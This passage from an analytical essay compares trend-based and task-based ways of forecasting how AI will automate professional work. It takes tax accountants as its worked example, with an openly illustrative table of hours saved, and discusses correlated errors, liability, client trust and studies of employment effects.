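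Real errors are often correlated, because a model that misunderstands the client's situation will fail many criteria at once. If 80% of tasks are routine, with 99.5% reliability per criterion, and 20% are unusual, with 87%, the average is still 97%, but the model completes 62% of tasks instead of the 22% it would complete if errors were independent. It fails nearly all of the unusual tasks, which make up just over half of its failures. With correlated errors, completion starts higher and the jump is smaller, but progress can stall until the model learns to handle the unusual tasks.

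Gemini 4 Argon completed 27% of Harvey's legal tasks, but it would have completed only about 15% if its errors were independent, which suggests that the errors are somewhat correlated. Differences in the number of criteria per task could explain part of the gap.

Once AI can do a task to the required standard, a firm can hand it over quickly. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

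### From capability to jobs

Neither method gives much information about who is responsible for a mistake. In the US, a paid tax preparer must sign the return and can face penalties for errors. Mousa reports that some malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis unless a doctor has reviewed it. Licensing rules also reserve certain acts for people with the right qualification, however good the software is. Legislators and professional bodies can change these rules, but no benchmark measures how quickly they will do so.

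Trust is equally hard to put into a forecast. A client may accept an AI system's summary of a contract and still want a person's advice on whether to sign it. Clients who pay for reassurance may be slow to switch to software even if it gives better advice, while people who can't afford a lawyer may start using it at once.

Growing demand can offset automation's effect on employment. If AI halves the hours needed for each case and the number of cases doubles, employment stays the same. Cheaper legal advice could bring in many new clients, but cheaper audits may not increase demand much, because a company needs only one a year.

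Workers with access to the same AI tools have fared differently. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 Danish occupations, including accounting and law. The two studies measure different groups over different periods, so both could be right, but AI capability alone would not have predicted either result.

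### A combined forecast for tax accountants

A better method would use the profession's task list to decide what to measure and the general trend to estimate how fast performance on those tasks will improve. Tax accountants are a useful example because Frey and Osborne thought accounting would be very easy to automate.

The table divides a 40-hour week into five parts and gives each part's all-pass rate today and at the end of 2029, assuming that errors halve every 18 months. That allows two halvings, so the rule of thumb is to take the square root of today's rate twice. A person checks everything, which takes a fixed share of the original time, and redoes whatever fails. The hours saved equal the task's hours times the difference between the pass rate and the checking share. If the difference is negative, the accountant does the work without AI.

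| Task | Hours | Pass rate, 2026 | Pass rate, 2029 | Checking | Saved, 2026 | Saved, 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine returns | 14 | 60% | 88% | 20% | 5.6 | 9.5 |
| Unusual tax problems | 8 | 11% | 58% | 30% | 0 | 2.2 |
| Collecting clients' records | 5 | 40% | 80% | 20% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Advising clients | 10 | 2% | 38% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Signing, and dealing with the tax authority | 3 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
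| Total | 40 | | | | 6.6 | 14.7 |

Only the 11% comes from a test, Surge AI's tax assignments, and work can pass that test by meeting just 95% of the criteria. The other figures are invented to show the method. A real forecast would need time diaries from accountants and a separate test of each task.

By 2029, AI could save about 37% of accountants' hours. If half of firms achieve that saving, the same amount of work will need 18% fewer accountants. Employment would then fall by 10% if demand grew by 10%, and wouldn't fall if demand grew by about 23%. A forecaster who looked only at today's tasks would have predicted a saving of just 6.6 hours, while one who applied GPT-5.5's GDPval score to the whole week would have predicted far too large a saving.

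The weakest assumption may be that the accountant catches every mistake. Surge AI gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An agent correctly said that either date would satisfy the residence rule for excluding up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would no longer qualify if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. A busy accountant could easily approve that answer because everything in it is true.

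### Which observations would favour each method?

A trend-based forecast deserves more weight if a general capability index accurately predicts new models' scores on professional tests that nobody has trained for, or if error rates fall at similar speeds across professions, including ones for which developers buy little training data. The task-based approach looks better if scores in some professions stall while the index keeps rising, or if a profession's scores jump only after developers pay experts in that field.

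Recent evidence slightly favours the task-based approach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol. The score barely changed on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, from 60.9 to 61.2, but more than doubled on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, from 18.1% to 41.4%. OpenAI says it gave the newer model targeted training for professional environments. The score on Epoch AI's index did improve, from 162 to 166, but Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks the new score down into 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 for software engineering despite a lower overall score, so the best model for one kind of work isn't always the one with the highest general score.

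Forecasters could compare the two approaches by publishing predictions from both in advance. They could pick 20 professions, write private tests for each, and predict next year's all-pass rates once from a general capability index and once from a task-by-task review. Half of the professions should be ones that AI developers have mostly ignored. If the index predicts results in those professions as well as it does in law and finance, forecasters can probably skip the task-by-task review when predicting capability, but not when predicting employment.
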